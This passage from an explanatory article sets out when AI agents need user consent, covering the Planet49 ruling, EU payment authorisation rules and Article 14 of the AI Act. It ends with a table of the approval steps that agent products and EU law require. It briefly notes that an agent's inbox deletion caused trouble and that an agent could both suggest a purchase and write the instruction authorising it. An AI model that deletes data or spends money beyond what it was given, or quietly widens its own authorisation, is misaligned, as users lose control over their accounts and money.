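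The signed instruction is a standing rule for a single purchase, much narrower than "never spend money" or "ask me first". But the agent writes the description of what the user wants, and she confirms it. If she said "a tablet for drawing" and the agent wrote "a graphics tablet, new or refurbished", she has authorized a refurbished one even if she didn't notice those words. The record would help settle a dispute over whether the agent followed its instructions, but it wouldn't show whether she thought of accepting a refurbished tablet herself. It wouldn't even show whether buying a tablet was her idea, because a proactive agent could both suggest the purchase and draft the instruction.

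### Silence isn't consent

European law has long distinguished a deliberate act from silence. In 2013, the German company Planet49 ran an online lottery whose entry page included a pre-ticked checkbox that allowed the company to place cookies on the visitor's device and track their browsing for advertising. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in October 2019 that leaving the box ticked was not valid consent.

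The court's reasoning was largely about evidence. Someone who leaves a box ticked may not have read the text beside it, or may not have noticed the box, so nobody can tell from the tick whether they agreed. The court also held that pressing the button to enter the lottery didn't count as consent to the cookies, because consent has to be specific. In the terms used for agents, the scope of that click covered entering the lottery but not tracking. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, also rules out consent by silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity.

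These rules apply to companies that need consent to handle someone's personal data or to store and read information on their device. A company can often use data without consent if it needs the data to provide a service the user has requested. The rules also don't cover most of what an assistant does. If the illustrator's agent announced that it would email the magazine unless she objected within ten minutes, Planet49 wouldn't forbid the email, because no general EU rule requires her consent before her own software writes to a client. But the ruling does give a good reason to distrust such a design, since her silence may only mean that she was drawing.

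EU consumer law requires buyers to agree explicitly to extra charges. If an online shop adds a charge through a default option that the buyer has to reject, such as pre-selected insurance, the buyer can claim the money back.

### When is a payment authorised?

Payment law is stricter, and it binds the user's bank or other payment provider. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which has applied since 2018 and still governs payments in December 2026, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series that includes it. If she didn't, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day. The bank's record that her card was used doesn't necessarily prove that she authorised the payment.

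For most online payments, the bank must also check at least two of three things: something the payer knows, such as a password; something she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as her fingerprint. The check must be tied to a specific amount and recipient. If the illustrator approves €280 to one shop, her agent can't use that approval to pay €310 or to pay another shop. Exceptions include many payments of up to €30.

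Linking the check to an amount and a recipient works well when the buyer is present. It is harder when an agent will choose the shop and the price next month, and the 2015 directive wasn't written with such agents in mind. OpenAI hasn't yet had to deal with this in Wallet. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that on December 2 the company extended dots to Plus and Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, but extended Wallet only to Plus subscribers in the United States.

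The directive has a rule for people who agree to a payment without fixing the amount, as when a hotel charges a guest's card afterwards. The payer can usually get a refund within eight weeks if the business took more than she could reasonably have expected, given her past spending and the circumstances. This is one of the few legal tests of what a vague authorisation covers, and courts could perhaps apply a similar test to a request to an agent.

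None of this protects a buyer who approves the wrong thing. If the illustrator approves a tablet that doesn't fit her computer, the payment is still authorised, and she has to resolve the problem with the shop. EU law generally gives her 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase, so the tablet order is often easier to reverse than a sent email.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Those people must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system, which the Act calls automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since explaining automation bias to the students in Skitka's study reduced only one of the two kinds of error.

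For most systems, Article 14 requires that a person be able to step in, but not that they approve each action. This is closer to monitoring a system and being able to stop it than to making a request. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement in areas such as policing and border control.

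The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and border control. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for most of the listed uses. Whether Article 14 applies to anyone in December 2026 depends on that postponement. Either way, it doesn't cover an assistant that chases invoices, though it could cover the same assistant if a company used it to sort job applications.

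### Where each line falls

The table shows what the user must do before an agent takes each kind of action. A "standing rule" includes a permission the user gives once, such as connecting an account. "Unclear" marks actions that the product rules above don't settle. Those rules are most specific about money and passwords and least specific about deletion, although deletion was the problem with Summer Yue's inbox.

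| Action | Dots and Wallet | Muse | Duet | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Standing rule, then nothing for background research | Standing rule | Standing rule | Deliberate consent for some data, nothing for data a requested service needs |
| Drafting | Nothing | Nothing to prepare an order | Nothing | Nothing |
| Sending | Approval in OpenAI's example; a Custom Rule can require it | Separate permission from reading | Approval, under Anthropic's general promise | No general rule |
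| Spending | Approval of each purchase; the user's own act for transfers | Approval of each purchase | Approval, under the same promise | Consent, usually with a two-part check |
| Deleting | A standing rule if the user writes one, otherwise unclear | Unclear | Approval, under the same promise | No general rule |
| Changing credentials | The user's own act for passwords | Unclear | Unclear | No general rule |
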